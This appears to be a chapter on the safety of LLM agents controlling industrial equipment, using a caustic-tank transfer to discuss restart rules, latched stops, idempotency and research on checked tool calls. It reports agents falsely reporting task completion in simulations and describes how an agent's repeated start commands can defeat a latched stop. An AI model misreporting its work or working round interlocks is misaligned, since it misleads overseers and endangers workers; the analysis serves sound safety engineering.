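US law already requires investigations, but says less about raw data. Under paragraph (m) of OSHA's process-safety rule, an employer must investigate every incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical. On a covered process, that can include a near miss in which a level switch worked as intended. The investigation must start within 48 hours. The team must include somebody who knows the process and, if a contractor's work was involved, one of the contractor's employees. The report must give:

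- the date of the incident
- the date the investigation began
- a description of what happened
- the factors that contributed
- any recommendations

The employer must resolve the recommendations promptly, document the corrective actions, review the report with the affected workers and keep it for five years. A parallel federal rule on the eCFR site requires the same report contents and retention period.

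Both rules set a retention period for the report, but paragraph (m) sets none for the logs behind it. The controller in the earlier example could overwrite its readings more than 300 times within the 48 hours allowed. A plant could meet that deadline with a knowledgeable team and still be unable to explain what contributed to the incident. Regulators had no reason to expect that a routine software tool might delete the main evidence within minutes, so the plant has to set its own, much shorter deadline for copying data.

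### Restoring quickly or preserving first

Release engineers want rollback to be fast (AWS's target is less than five minutes), while investigators want everything left untouched until they have a copy. These goals conflict less in a plant than they seem to, because restoring control of the equipment and restoring the agent are separate jobs.

Restoring control can be urgent. A reactor may need cooling within seconds, so the fallback controller should take over at once, before anyone copies files. Restoring the agent is rarely as urgent once the fallback is working. The caustic tank has three transfers a day, with nearly eight hours between them, so spending 20 minutes copying files might not delay any of them.

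Preparation shortens the wait further. If the gateway and controllers have been sending their entries to outside storage, engineers need to copy only what remains in the agent's memory. They can also start version 4 on a spare machine and leave version 5's machine paused and disconnected. The plant has to pay for a second machine, but it can then roll back quickly and still keep the evidence.

The choice is harder for a company that runs 200 tanks with one agent and has too few operators to take over. Copying everything from every site could stop production for a day. The company could instead copy everything from the sites where the fault appeared and from a few where it didn't, for comparison. At the others, it could save the settings and recent orders before rolling back. This could lose evidence of a second fault, but that risk is more reasonable than leaving 200 processes without adequate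 supervision.

Protecting people takes priority over preserving evidence. If restarting a server is the only way to regain control, the operator should restart it and note the time and what was lost.

The engineers then have less reason to trust version 4, because they can't rule out that both versions share the fault. The Knight case is a warning against assuming that software is safe just because it is old. Version 4 should only read data, while an operator runs the transfers, until engineers have tested it on the plant's current settings and liquid levels.

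## Why machines are not allowed to restart by themselves

After the rollback, the caustic pump is off and the tank holds about 330 litres, with 120 still to be added. The agent could be ready to continue within seconds of the network link returning. Machine-safety engineers would still keep the pump off, because their rule is that the end of a stop, the return of power or the reset of a control must not by itself start a machine. Starting it takes a separate, deliberate command.

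### The injuries behind the rule

People approach machines that have stopped. Suppose a worker sees the idle pump and loosens its hose to look for a blockage. If the pump restarts when the link returns, caustic sprays out at 20 litres a minute. Ten litres would escape in the 30 seconds it might take somebody to reach the stop button. A jammed conveyor or a robot arm waiting for a signal is also dangerous because it looks switched off.

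OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial* describes injuries to service workers from machines that start unexpectedly or release stored energy. The compliance-training company J. J. Keller attributes nearly 10% of serious accidents in many industries to failure to control hazardous energy during servicing and maintenance. That figure includes burst steam lines and falling loads as well as restarts, so it overstates the harm from restarts.

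The international standard ISO 14118 defines unexpected start-up as any start that puts people at risk because they did not expect it. The causes it covers include faults in the control system, a person touching a start control at the wrong moment, power returning after a cut, and outside forces such as gravity. An agent's badly timed command is most like a person touching the control, because in both cases the equipment works correctly and only the timing is wrong.

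### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 contains the rule. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) repeats most of it almost word for word. The table applies the main provisions to the caustic pump.

| Situation | Requirement | At the caustic pump |
|---|---|---|
| Starting, or restarting after any stoppage | Somebody deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose | A person presses start |
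| A stop and a start conflict | The stop has priority | A stop button overrides the agent's order |
| Somebody releases an emergency stop | The release may only permit a restart | The pump stays off |
| Power or the network fails or returns | This must not create a hazard or an unexpected start | The pump stays off when the link returns |
| The machine has two control positions | Using one blocks the other, except for stops | The agent cannot start a pump that an operator is running from the panel |
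| Nobody can check the danger zone, and nothing prevents a start while people are in it | A sound or light gives them time to leave | A horn sounds before the pump runs |

The Regulation changes two of these provisions in ways that affect agents. The Directive's section on supply failures, as published on EUR-Lex, covers only power, while the Regulation adds failures of the communication network. The Directive also requires a machine under wireless control to stop automatically if it loses the signal. The Regulation requires only that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation, which allows equipment to keep running when that is safer than stopping.

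The Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. Sellers may continue to supply machines that entered the market under the Directive before that date, under the transitional rules on EUR-Lex. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027. But the general starting date was unchanged in August, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The July amendment on AI, as published on EUR-Lex, does not change the rules on starting and stopping.

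The duties apply to manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. The Regulation exempts machines designed specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so some of the equipment that agents now control may be exempt.

The extra requirements for high-risk AI that the Commission must add by August 2028 may not cover the caustic agent either. According to a UK government memorandum reproduced in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI used only for automation or optimisation does not perform a safety function and is therefore not high-risk. The boundary is not entirely clear, however, because the definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers people. The restart rule applies to the machine whether or not the agent is high-risk.

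### Locks for people working on a machine

US law has a stricter rule for servicing equipment. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires workers to cut the machine off from its energy sources and normally to fit a lock that keeps it off. The lock must go on a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a disconnect switch or line valve, and not on a push button, selector switch or other control-circuit device.

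By that definition, a software block at the gateway doesn't count as isolation either. Before opening the caustic hose, the worker should lock both the pump's disconnect switch and the valve, relieve any pressure left in the hose, and check that the pump is isolated. Each lock identifies the worker who fitted it, and normally only that worker removes it, after the work area has been inspected.

If a device can't be locked, OSHA allows a warning tag instead, but cautions that tags provide no physical restraint and may give a false sense of security. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to start the pump also provides no physical restraint.

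The lockout rule generally doesn't cover normal production unless a worker has to bypass a guard or reach into a danger zone. Someone just standing beside the pump depends on how its controls handle a stop.

### How a latched stop works

A latched stop stays in effect after its cause is gone. The oldest kind needs no software. Many motors have a start button that springs back when the operator lets go. Pressing it closes a relay, which connects the motor to the supply and closes a small contact wired in parallel with the button. Current through that contact keeps the relay closed. Pressing the stop button or losing power opens both the relay and the contact. When the power returns, the contact is still open, so the motor stays off until someone presses the start button.

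With an ordinary on-off switch, the motor restarts as soon as the power returns, because the switch is still on. Electricians use both this circuit and one that keeps the motor off, and their choice determines whether each motor restarts after a power cut.

A programmable controller can do the same job with a stored value, here called the stop memory. Any safety stop sets it. A reset clears it only if the cause of the stop has gone, and a start command works only while the memory is clear. If a worker presses the emergency stop during the caustic transfer, the controller ignores start commands until the cause has gone and a reset has cleared the memory.

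| Time | Event | Stop memory | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent orders the transfer | Clear | On |
| 09:09 | A worker presses the emergency stop | Set | Off |
| 09:10 | The agent sends another start command, which the controller discards | Set | Off |
| 09:15 | The worker releases the button and an operator resets the controller | Clear | Off |
| 09:16 | The operator presses start | Clear | On |

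The controller has to discard the 09:10 command. If it queued the command instead, the reset at 09:15 would start the pump. The same would happen if the agent had written "run" into the controller's memory and left it there. The program should therefore respond only to a new command that arrives after the reset.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows a machine either to lose power immediately or to use power to come to a controlled halt and then lose it. In both cases, a person has to release the stop by hand at the device used to activate it.

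The stop memory also has to survive a restart of the controller, or else the controller should always start up with it set. Otherwise, a reboot could erase a stop held only in the controller's temporary memory. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026), from a research project at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, shows how software might trigger such a reboot. It describes an agent that defends an industrial network against intruders and can decide by itself to reboot either of two water-tank processes. The agent's only information is six counts of network traffic, so it has no reading of the water level and no sign of whether anybody is working on a tank. The researchers tested it on a replica network and left operational safety to future work.

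### What a held or stopped batch needs before it continues

A latch keeps the pump off, but it doesn't determine where the transfer should resume. Batch plants often use a set of states from ISA-88, a standard that the International Society of Automation first published in 1995. The states are examples that a plant can adapt.

| State | Condition of the transfer | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
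| Held | The program has reached a planned waiting point, with the pump off and the valve shut | A restart command |
| Restarting | The program is preparing to continue, for instance by checking the level and opening the valve | The preparation succeeds, and the transfer runs again |
| Stopped | The program has ended the transfer in an orderly way | A reset to idle, then a new start |
| Aborted | The program has shut down quickly, perhaps without its usual closing steps | A reset to idle, then a new start |

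A held transfer can resume where it left off because the program still has a count of 180 litres delivered and 120 to go, although somebody should compare that with the level gauge. After a stop or an abort, restarting begins a new transfer, so an operator has to work out a new order for the remainder.

After an aborted transfer, someone should inspect the equipment before the reset, because the valve may be half open or the hose still under pressure. ISA-88 organises production and isn't a safety standard, so a plant has to add that inspection itself. The plant also has to decide who may send each command. It could reasonably let the agent hold, stop or abort a transfer at any time but reserve the restart and reset commands for people.

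### Equipment that is more dangerous when it stays off

For some equipment, waiting for a person to restart it is riskier than letting it restart by itself. Suppose a reactor warms by 2 degrees a minute without cooling, and its reaction runs out of control at 20 degrees above the normal temperature. If a brief power cut stops the cooling pump, the pump has to restart within ten minutes. If the only operator is 15 minutes away, a manual restart comes too late.

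Ventilation and drainage raise the same problem. A fan that clears solvent vapour from a storeroom should come back on before the vapour can reach an explosive concentration. A drainage pit that holds 600 litres and takes in 40 litres a minute will overflow in 15 minutes if its pump stays off. Power cuts are more likely in storms, when the most water is coming in and staff may have trouble reaching the site.

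Electricity networks routinely restart by themselves. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a lightning strike or a branch that touches the wires and falls away. A device called a recloser disconnects the line, waits for a moment and reconnects it. If the fault is still there, the recloser tries again, usually no more than three or four times in total, and then leaves the line disconnected until a crew resets the device. Without reclosers, a brief fault could leave a village without power for hours.

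Even reclosers can be dangerous. If a broken line is lying on dry grass, each attempt to reconnect it could start a fire, so some utilities switch off automatic reclosing when the fire risk is high. They also switch it off while crews work on a live line.

The law accepts much of this argument. Under the Regulation, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A machine also doesn't need an emergency stop if the stop wouldn't reduce the risk. In the US, the lockout rule doesn't cover installations that electric utilities control for generating and distributing power. It also exempts some work on pressurised pipelines, such as gas and water mains, if the employer demonstrates that continuous service is essential, that a shutdown is impractical, and that documented procedures and special equipment protect the workers.

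So it would be wrong to program every machine in a plant to stay off after every interruption, because that might prevent some crushed hands but cause a reactor explosion.

### How to tell the two kinds of equipment apart

What a machine should do after a power cut depends first on whether a person can reach it before the stoppage causes harm, and then on whether that harm would be worse than the harm from an unexpected start. The table gives rough judgements for each machine.

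| Equipment | If it stays off | If it restarts by itself | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling pump | The reaction may run out of control within minutes | Little danger if guards cover the moving parts | Restart automatically |
| Storeroom fan | Vapour builds up | Little danger if the blades are enclosed and the motor can't cause a spark | Restart automatically |
| Drainage pump | The pit floods | It may injure somebody working in the pit | Restart automatically, with a lock for workers |
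| Overhead power line | Customers lose power | Shock or fire if the line is down | A few attempts, then stay off |
| Robot arm | Production is late | It may hit somebody | Wait for a person |
| Caustic transfer pump | The batch is late | Caustic may spray from an open hose or go into the wrong tank | Wait for a person |

The machines that can safely restart by themselves also tend to do continuous work. Restarting a cooling pump resumes the cooling, but a transfer pump has a fixed amount to deliver. If its controller has lost the record of how much it has already pumped, an automatic restart can put too much caustic in the tank.

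A delay in restarting a transfer pump can do harm. A 50% caustic solution starts to solidify at around 12 °C, so it could block an unheated pipe on a winter night. But a blockage takes long enough to form that somebody can come and check the pump first.

Whether a machine may restart by itself depends as much on why it stopped as on what type of machine it is. The cooling pump should restart after a power cut, but not after a worker has pressed its emergency stop or a detector has found a leak. The controller therefore needs to store the reason for each stop and use it to decide whether to allow an automatic restart.

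Engineers should make these decisions in advance and put them into simple, fixed logic. A float switch can restart a drainage pump, and a timer can restart several cooling pumps one after another so that their high starting currents don't overload the supply. Neither job needs an agent. If an agent judged during a power cut whether a pump was safe to restart, it would be making a safety decision, which CISA's guidance almost rules out for LLMs.

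### How an agent can defeat the rule

The restart rule works on the assumption that a start command comes from a person who has considered the danger, or from fixed logic that engineers have judged safe. An agent can violate that assumption without disabling any protection.

Suppose the link drops at 09:09 and the controller stops the pump, but treats this as an ordinary stop and doesn't set the stop memory. A worker loosens the hose. At 09:14 the agent's software restarts, finds the transfer unfinished and sends a new start command. Every interlock permits the start because the tank is well below the level switch's setting, the valves are in the right position and nobody has pressed an emergency stop. The pump starts and sprays caustic from the open hose. The controller's log would correctly record this as a commanded start, not as the pump restarting by itself.

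Such a command probably does not satisfy the Regulation's requirement for "voluntary actuation of a control device". It is more natural to treat the pump as being in automatic mode, where it may restart without a person only if doing so is not hazardous. Under either reading, the design failed to protect the worker.

Setting the stop memory after every lost connection would help, but an agent can still undermine a latched stop by repeating its start command. If it retries every ten seconds, the pump will start, on average, about five seconds after a reset. An operator who resets the controller just to clear an alarm would have very little time to warn the worker at the hose.

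Open-RMF, an open-source system that assigns tasks to fleets of robots in places such as hospitals, has a related problem. In the online discussion *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF*, alex-roba (2025) asked what happens when a robot breaks down in the middle of a task. A contributor replied that operators generally take the robot out of service, cancel its task, repair it and then return it to service. They also have to switch off its "idle behaviors", because otherwise the system may continue to send it to a charger or a parking place even after the task is cancelled. Once operators return the robot to service, the system starts giving it tasks again, so that step is effectively their permission for it to restart.

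### Who should release the equipment

The controller should treat the agent as a separate source of commands and refuse its commands to start the pump after any stop the agent didn't order. A person then has to release the pump to the agent, using a control that the agent can't operate through the network.

A release should cover one job rather than restore the agent's full authority. For the interrupted transfer, it might allow the agent to pump up to 120 litres into tank 2 within the next ten minutes, which takes the pump six minutes. If the agent asked for 300 litres again, the controller would refuse. The release would also end if the link dropped a second time, so an agent restarting at 09:25 could not use permission given at 09:16.

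The right person to give the release depends on why the pump stopped:

- **A worker's lock.** That worker removes it, and nobody else can release the pump in the meantime.
- **An emergency stop.** The operator goes to the pump and finds out why somebody pressed the button.
- **A trip of the level switch.** A supervisor waits until somebody has found the cause, because the agent or the controller has already made a serious mistake.
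- **A lost link or a power cut.** The operator on shift checks the hose, the valves and the tank level, in person or with the help of somebody on site.

The agent can ask for a release and supply its readings, but those readings should not be the only evidence. The agent's developers and the model's vendor shouldn't give the release either, because they may know that the software is working again but can't tell from their desks whether the hose is connected.

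When a person must approve every restart, a transfer that stops at night may wait until morning, and operators at a plant whose link fails ten times a day will soon approve restarts without looking. It is better to reduce the number of stops. The local controller already has the 300-litre order, so it could finish the transfer without the agent when the link drops, as long as its own gauge and the level switch are working. The pump would then stop at 450 litres, and nobody would need to restart it.

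## How an agent should treat an action whose outcome is unknown

If the local controller finishes the interrupted transfer by itself, the agent only has to read the result when the link returns. A transfer that stopped, or may have stopped, at an unrecorded point is harder to handle. The agent's software then has no result for the order, and something has to decide whether to send it again.

### What agent software does after a restart

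OpenClaw, the agent framework that Cardenas and colleagues connected to robots, resumes interrupted work by default. According to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, a planned shutdown records which sessions are working and aborts them. At the next start, each interrupted session receives one new message telling the agent to resume, but first to "check the current state of anything that was in progress". The same happens after a crash if a record of the unfinished run survives. If the main program hangs for five minutes, long enough for the caustic pump to move 100 litres, a watchdog kills the program, and eligible work resumes after the restart.

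This is a reasonable default for office work because OpenClaw doesn't replay the unfinished command, and the agent still has the transcript of what it was doing. But the message is only an instruction, so it can't prevent the caustic agent from ordering 300 litres without checking the tank level, and the agent can check only if it has a tool that reads the level. OpenClaw also warns that "effects are not guaranteed exactly once". Messages that were waiting when the program stopped run after the restart. If an operator had typed "start the transfer" a second time just before a crash, the agent would receive the instruction to resume and then the repeated request.

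A setting called OPENCLAW_GATEWAY_RESTART_RESUME_SCOPE can prevent this. Its value is a token, which can be any text, that the software records with each piece of work. After a restart, the software resumes only work that carries the current token. Messages waiting behind work with an old token end without running.

OpenClaw gives one token per deployment as an example, but that isn't enough for a plant, because a program that crashes in the middle of a deployment restarts with the same token and resumes the transfer. The plant's startup script would have to generate a new token each time the program starts. Scheduled jobs also follow their own retry rules, so engineers would need to check separately what happens to a transfer that starts on a timer.

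Cyclium, a smaller agent framework, marks an interrupted run as failed if it can't find a recovery policy for the agent. That is a safer default for a pump, but "failed" is a misleading label for a transfer that may have put 180 litres in the tank. Another program could retry the transfer because of that label. The record needs a separate status for an unknown outcome.

### Retries and idempotency keys

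Programs that communicate over a network often resend a request when they get no reply, because the message may have been lost. To make this safe, they can attach an idempotency key, a label that identifies the request. The receiver stores the labels of requests it has already handled. If a label arrives again, the receiver returns the earlier result without repeating the action. This way, a payment service can receive the same request five times and charge the card only once.

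A pump runs whenever its motor has power, so a repeated order for 300 litres delivers another 300 litres. The local controller can store a label for each order, such as "batch 41, caustic", and reject a second order with the same label. But the label shows only that the order arrived, not how much liquid moved. If the power fails after 180 litres and the controller still has the label afterwards, it rejects the repeated order and the batch stays 120 litres short. If it has lost the label, it accepts the order and pumps another 300 litres.

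The controller should therefore save the label and a running total in memory that survives a power cut. If it saves the total once a second, a power cut will leave the saved total off by about a third of a litre.

A label that depends on the time can let the controller accept the same order twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the label from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a block of time. If the blocks are an hour long, an agent that orders a transfer at 09:58, restarts and sends the order again at 10:02 will calculate a different label, and the controller will accept both orders. A batch number avoids this problem because it stays the same after a restart.

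Engineers can avoid some duplicates by having the agent specify a final level instead of an amount to add. Repeating "Fill tank 2 to 450 litres" adds nothing if the tank is already at 450. But this relies entirely on the gauge, and if the gauge were stuck at 150 litres, the pump would run until the level switch tripped. The level also can't show how much of the liquid is caustic if somebody has added water in the meantime.

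### The interrupted caustic transfer

Suppose the link drops nine minutes after the 300-litre order, before the agent has received any report of flow, and the controller stops the pump. Between 0 and 180 litres may have moved, depending on whether the order arrived and when the pump started.

| Already pumped | Level now | Level needed to hold another 300 litres | Level after another 120 litres |
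|---|---|---|---|
| 0 litres | 150 litres | 450, as intended | 270, which is 180 short |
| 90 litres | 240 litres | 540, which is 40 above the brim | 360, which is 90 short |
| 180 litres | 330 litres | 630, which is 130 above the brim | 450, as intended |

Repeating the order is right if nothing moved. If 180 litres moved, repeating it would bring the total to 630 litres in a 500-litre tank, and only the level switch would prevent a spill. Sending 120 litres can't overfill the tank in any of these cases, but it gives the right level in only one of them.

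A trustworthy level reading shows how much more the tank needs. If it holds 330 litres, it needs 120 more. As after a rollback, the reading has to agree with the drop in the supply tank's level, because a stuck gauge would still show 150 litres.

| Receiving tank | Supply tank | Likely explanation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 litres | No change | The pump never ran | Ask to send 300 litres again |
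| 330 litres | Down 180 litres | The pump ran for nine minutes | Ask to send 120 litres |
| 330 litres, then 350 a minute later | Still falling | The pump is still running | Order nothing, and stop the pump or alert the operator |
| 150 litres | Down 180 litres | The gauge is stuck, or the caustic went elsewhere | Stop and call the operator |
| No reading | No reading | Unknown | Wait for somebody to measure the level |

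The fourth row is the most dangerous because an agent that read only the receiving tank's gauge would conclude that the order had failed, and would seem to have good reason to send all 300 litres again.

In the second row, the agent should close the old order as partly completed and propose a new order for 120 litres, with its own label and a reference to the old order. The restart rules for machines then require a release before the pump runs. The agent should report the batch as complete only after readings from both tanks confirm the final amount.

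### Software that checks before it repeats

Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper (a layer of software around an agent's tools) that makes this kind of check automatically. Each action has a postcondition, a statement that should be true once the action has worked. When a reply is missing or ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and then tests the postcondition. It reports success if the postcondition is true, and sends the action again with the same idempotency key if it is false. If the test is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again, and reports failure once it runs out of attempts.

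The wrapper was tested on two simulated office jobs, activating a customer's account and sending a single welcome message, and recording an invoice. The simulator lost replies, delayed updates, completed only part of an action or created conflicts with other changes. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model did each job 25 times at each of three fault levels, with and without the wrapper. The table shows the share of runs in which an action happened twice.

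| Job and fault level | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. The reduction probably overstates the benefit for a well-designed agent, because the researchers told the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Even with the wrapper, one run in five produced a duplicate at the highest fault level.

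In a separate test on the customer job, Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with a version that checked the postcondition but never retried. The version without retries completed about 80% of its runs and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper completed 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. These differences are too small to show that retrying is harmful, but the researchers conclude that checking produced most of the benefit and that agents should use retries carefully.

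The wrapper would handle the caustic transfer badly. Its postcondition would be "the tank holds 450 litres", which is false at 330 litres, so the wrapper would resend the original order for all 300 litres. A false postcondition shows that the job isn't finished, but part of it may already be done. For a physical action, the software also has to measure how much is left and change the order.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses similar checks to protect the software's record of the world. A tool can run only if its precondition is true, for example that the drain is shut. After the tool runs, ToolGate checks the result against a postcondition. If the check fails, it discards the result and leaves the record unchanged.

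With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ToolGate passed between 86% and 93% of the software tasks in each of three groups, about three percentage points more than the best competing method. The tasks involved online services and data but no physical equipment.

Discarding a wrong answer from a search tool is sensible, but discarding a result at the tank could leave the software's record at 150 litres when the real level is 330. The next order would then pass its precondition check based on the outdated level. After a physical action whose outcome is unclear, the software should mark the recorded level as unreliable until a person or instrument measures it again.

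### Why no agent can guarantee everything

Better checks help only if there is information to check. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, proves a limit on what any agent can achieve without that information.

Imagine two possible histories of the caustic order. In the first, all 300 litres went in, and in the second, none did. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Pumping the order twice is unacceptable, and the equipment can neither discard a duplicate nor undo it.
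- Everything the agent can observe is the same in both histories, however long it waits.
- Only another attempt can fill the tank in the second history, and the same attempt would duplicate the transfer in the first.
- No outside event reveals which history is real or supplies the missing caustic.

Under these conditions, no agent can guarantee that it will never falsely report completion, never pump the order twice and always finish the job.

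To prove this, suppose the tank received nothing. The agent can't truthfully report completion, so it must eventually resend the order to finish the job. Until then, it sees the same things it would see if the tank had received all 300 litres, so in that case it would also resend the order and pump it twice. The agent can rule out a duplicate only by never resending the order, but then the empty tank is never filled.

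Choosing at random whether to retry doesn't help. To be certain of finishing when the tank is empty, the agent must be certain to retry eventually. Because it can't tell whether the tank is empty or full, it would also be certain to pump twice when the tank is full.

The result applies to any decision-maker, including a person or a far more capable model, because the problem is missing information. Li and colleagues don't present it as a new general principle. Engineers have long known that a computer can't always tell whether a failed request to another computer took effect.

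Engineers can use the theorem to decide what to change. They can install a level gauge so the agent can tell whether the caustic was already added, or use a controller that stores batch labels and discards duplicates. If neither is possible, they have to choose which guarantee to give up, and for caustic it should usually be the guarantee that the action finishes.

### Four cases with different permissions

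Li and colleagues built ADF-EA, a system that sits between an agent and its devices and decides which actions may go ahead. For each action, it uses a written contract that specifies when the action is allowed, what effect it should have, what evidence would establish that effect, and what may happen after an interruption.

The evidence requirements can be strict. In one simulated task, a heater has to reach a temperature between 79 and 81 °C. The contract requires three consecutive readings, one second apart and no more than 20 seconds old, from a sensor separate from the heater. The heater's confirmation that it accepted the command doesn't count as evidence of heat.

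The system then distinguishes four cases. The examples below apply them to the caustic tank.

| What the evidence shows | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action failed | Retry, if the contract allows it and the retry limit isn't used up | Both tank levels are unchanged and the motor never started |
| The action worked, but its effect has since been lost and the next step needs it | Repair the lost condition | The inlet valve opened, then a power cut closed it |
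| The outcome is unknown | Observe or stop | The level gauge is frozen |
| The effect still holds | Don't repeat the action | The inlet valve is already open |

The system counts retries and repairs differently. Reopening the valve doesn't mean that the first attempt failed, so it doesn't use up a retry, but it does count towards a separate limit on total physical actions. The agent can't avoid the retry rules by calling a second caustic order a "repair", because ADF-EA permits repairs only when the earlier action's outcome is resolved.

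An unknown outcome stays on record until evidence shows what happened. The agent can write a new plan, choose a different tool or switch to another supplier's device, but none of these erases the old order or resets its retry count. This protects against a weakness of the OpenClaw approach, in which the agent reads the transcript and decides for itself whether it has checked enough.

The transfer that stopped at 330 litres doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cases, because it was only partly completed and the right response is a smaller order. Li and colleagues partly anticipate this. Their rules require a new authorisation when an order's details change, and they warn that a contract must account for partial effects before it allows a retry. However, they acknowledge that partial effects that build up over time would need guarantees their current software doesn't provide. A plant would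 have to add its own rule for calculating and approving the remainder.

### How the rules worked in simulation

Li and colleagues compared four methods in a simulator whose devices have only true-or-false states, such as ready or not ready. The methods were ADF-EA, their own reproductions of ToolGate and the Verified Tool Calls algorithm, and a direct method that passed requests straight to the device. Each method ran once under each of 17 conditions, which included missing evidence, out-of-date readings and changes of plan. The task could be completed within the rules in 14 conditions, and the other three tested whether the method would stop.

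| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with adequate evidence, of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Reached the physical goal, of 14 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Improper repeated actions, all 17 conditions | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Reported completion with the goal unmet, of 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stopped unnecessarily, of 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Verified Tool Calls reached the physical goal in all 14 conditions, as ADF-EA did, but it repeated actions improperly. A test that checked only the final state would have missed this, the main difference between the two methods. The extra actions did no damage in this simulator, but with a caustic pump each one could have pumped another 300 litres.

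The comparison favours ADF-EA in some ways. Its developers chose the conditions, several of which test features that the other methods were never meant to have, such as a limit on actions that carries over to a new plan. The simulated device also couldn't recognise idempotency keys, which removed part of the protection that Verified Tool Calls relies on. The 17 conditions are variations on a few small tasks, and the tests didn't use a language model. The rules worked as designed in these situations, but the results can't provide a failure rate for a plant.

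Language models took part in household tests in which an agent had to put an object into a cabinet or box in a simulated home and leave the container closed. The tests included three such tasks, each run under two conditions.

In the first condition, something outside the agent's control closed the cabinet or box after the agent had opened it. ADF-EA blocked the agent from putting the object in until the agent had reopened the container. All three runs finished correctly, with one repair each.

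In the second condition, the agent put the object in the container, but the simulator withheld the evidence. ADF-EA blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agents eventually stopped without falsely reporting success. The objects were already in place and only the container still had to be closed, but all three tasks stayed unfinished because the software couldn't confirm the placement.

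In a related test with fixed requests, the evidence was only temporarily missing. A second look confirmed that the object was in place, and the task finished without repeating the action. At the caustic tank, the equivalent would be waiting for the foam to settle and reading the gauge again.

In another simulated task, an agent had to turn off a light, close a door and lock it. Without ADF-EA, two models each falsely reported completion in 6 of 18 runs. With it, neither model made a false report in any valid run, although connection failures cut two runs short. The extra checking took time, and one model needed 118 calls instead of 89.

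A capable agent may need less enforcement than these results suggest. In a larger set of household tasks, the researchers gave agents the same written recovery policy with and without ADF-EA. Both groups completed all 25 tasks that the policy allowed them to finish, and neither falsely reported success. However, the agents without ADF-EA sent ten commands to unavailable devices.

ADF-EA also failed on a task that all three of the other, simpler methods completed. The researchers fixed the contracts and software, then tried six new combinations of actions. ADF-EA completed five. The sixth required one condition to stay false while the agent worked on something else. The condition was already false, but ADF-EA wrongly required an action to make it false, so it stopped before starting the task. A plant could have a similar fault with an instruction such as "keep the drain closed" if the software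 refused to start a transfer because no step in the plan closes the drain, even though it is already shut.

### What the rules assume about the plant

Li and colleagues also prove that their rules never authorise a false report of completion or an unjustified repeat, provided that several assumptions hold. Each can fail at the caustic tank:

- **The contracts are correct.** If an engineer writes 540 litres instead of 450 as the final level, the software will enforce the wrong target.
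- **The evidence is true.** A stuck gauge can make a successful transfer look like a failed one.
- **The evidence is still current when the pump starts.** Somebody might add 100 litres of water between the reading and the order.
- **Every command goes through the system.** An operator who starts the pump at the panel changes the level without the software recording an action.
- **The listed conditions cover the whole task.** A level of 450 litres doesn't establish that the right chemical is in the tank.

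The proof covers the written rules but not every line of the program, and it doesn't guarantee that an authorised action is physically safe. For that, Li and colleagues add the stricter condition that any repeat must be safe in every history that fits the evidence. The 120-litre order meets this condition for overflow, because the tank can hold it whether 0 or 180 litres went in before, but the 300-litre order doesn't.

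These experiments all took place in simulation. On real equipment, the software would depend on sensors that drift, valves that leak and people who work around it.

### Leaving the decision to an operator

A robot runtime called rosclaw handles interrupted work more strictly. Its name is similar to that of the ROSClaw software by Cardenas and colleagues, but Li and colleagues treat the two separately and don't assume that one implements the other.

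On an early version of its page, the rosclaw project advertised that its software would automatically try to reset the robot's surroundings after a failed physical action and record the failure as training data. According to Li and colleagues, who consulted the project's documentation in August 2026, the runtime now keeps the outcome of an interrupted action on real hardware marked as unknown after a restart. It doesn't repeat the action automatically, and it requests an emergency stop. A recovery gate then blocks further work until an operator has reviewed what happened. Li and colleagues haven't tested these features.

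Beam Bots, another software package for robots, has a similar block. If part of its shutdown procedure fails, it enters an error state because the hardware may not be safe, and nobody can rearm the robot until an operator acknowledges the problem.

An operator can look into the tank, smell a leak or ask a colleague whether the pump was running. In terms of the impossibility proof, this adds information that the agent didn't have. If the operator presses "continue" without checking anything, the decision is no better informed than the agent's. The gate should therefore open only after the operator enters a measurement, such as the tank level in litres.

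For a reactor's cooling pump, the gate would have to hand control to the fallback instead of requesting an emergency stop.

### Lost work and duplicated work

A plant that never repeats an uncertain action will sometimes leave work undone, and a plant that always repeats it will sometimes do the work twice. The better choice depends on the cost of each mistake and on how likely it is that the action already took effect. If stopping costs the same whatever happened, repeating has the lower expected cost when:

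chance that the action already took effect × cost of a duplicate < cost of stopping

Suppose a duplicate caustic order ruins a batch worth $20,000, and stopping to investigate costs $500 in delay. Repeating the order without investigating would make sense only if the chance that caustic had already moved were below 2.5%. When a link drops nine minutes into a transfer, the pump has probably been running for most of that time, so the chance is far higher than that.

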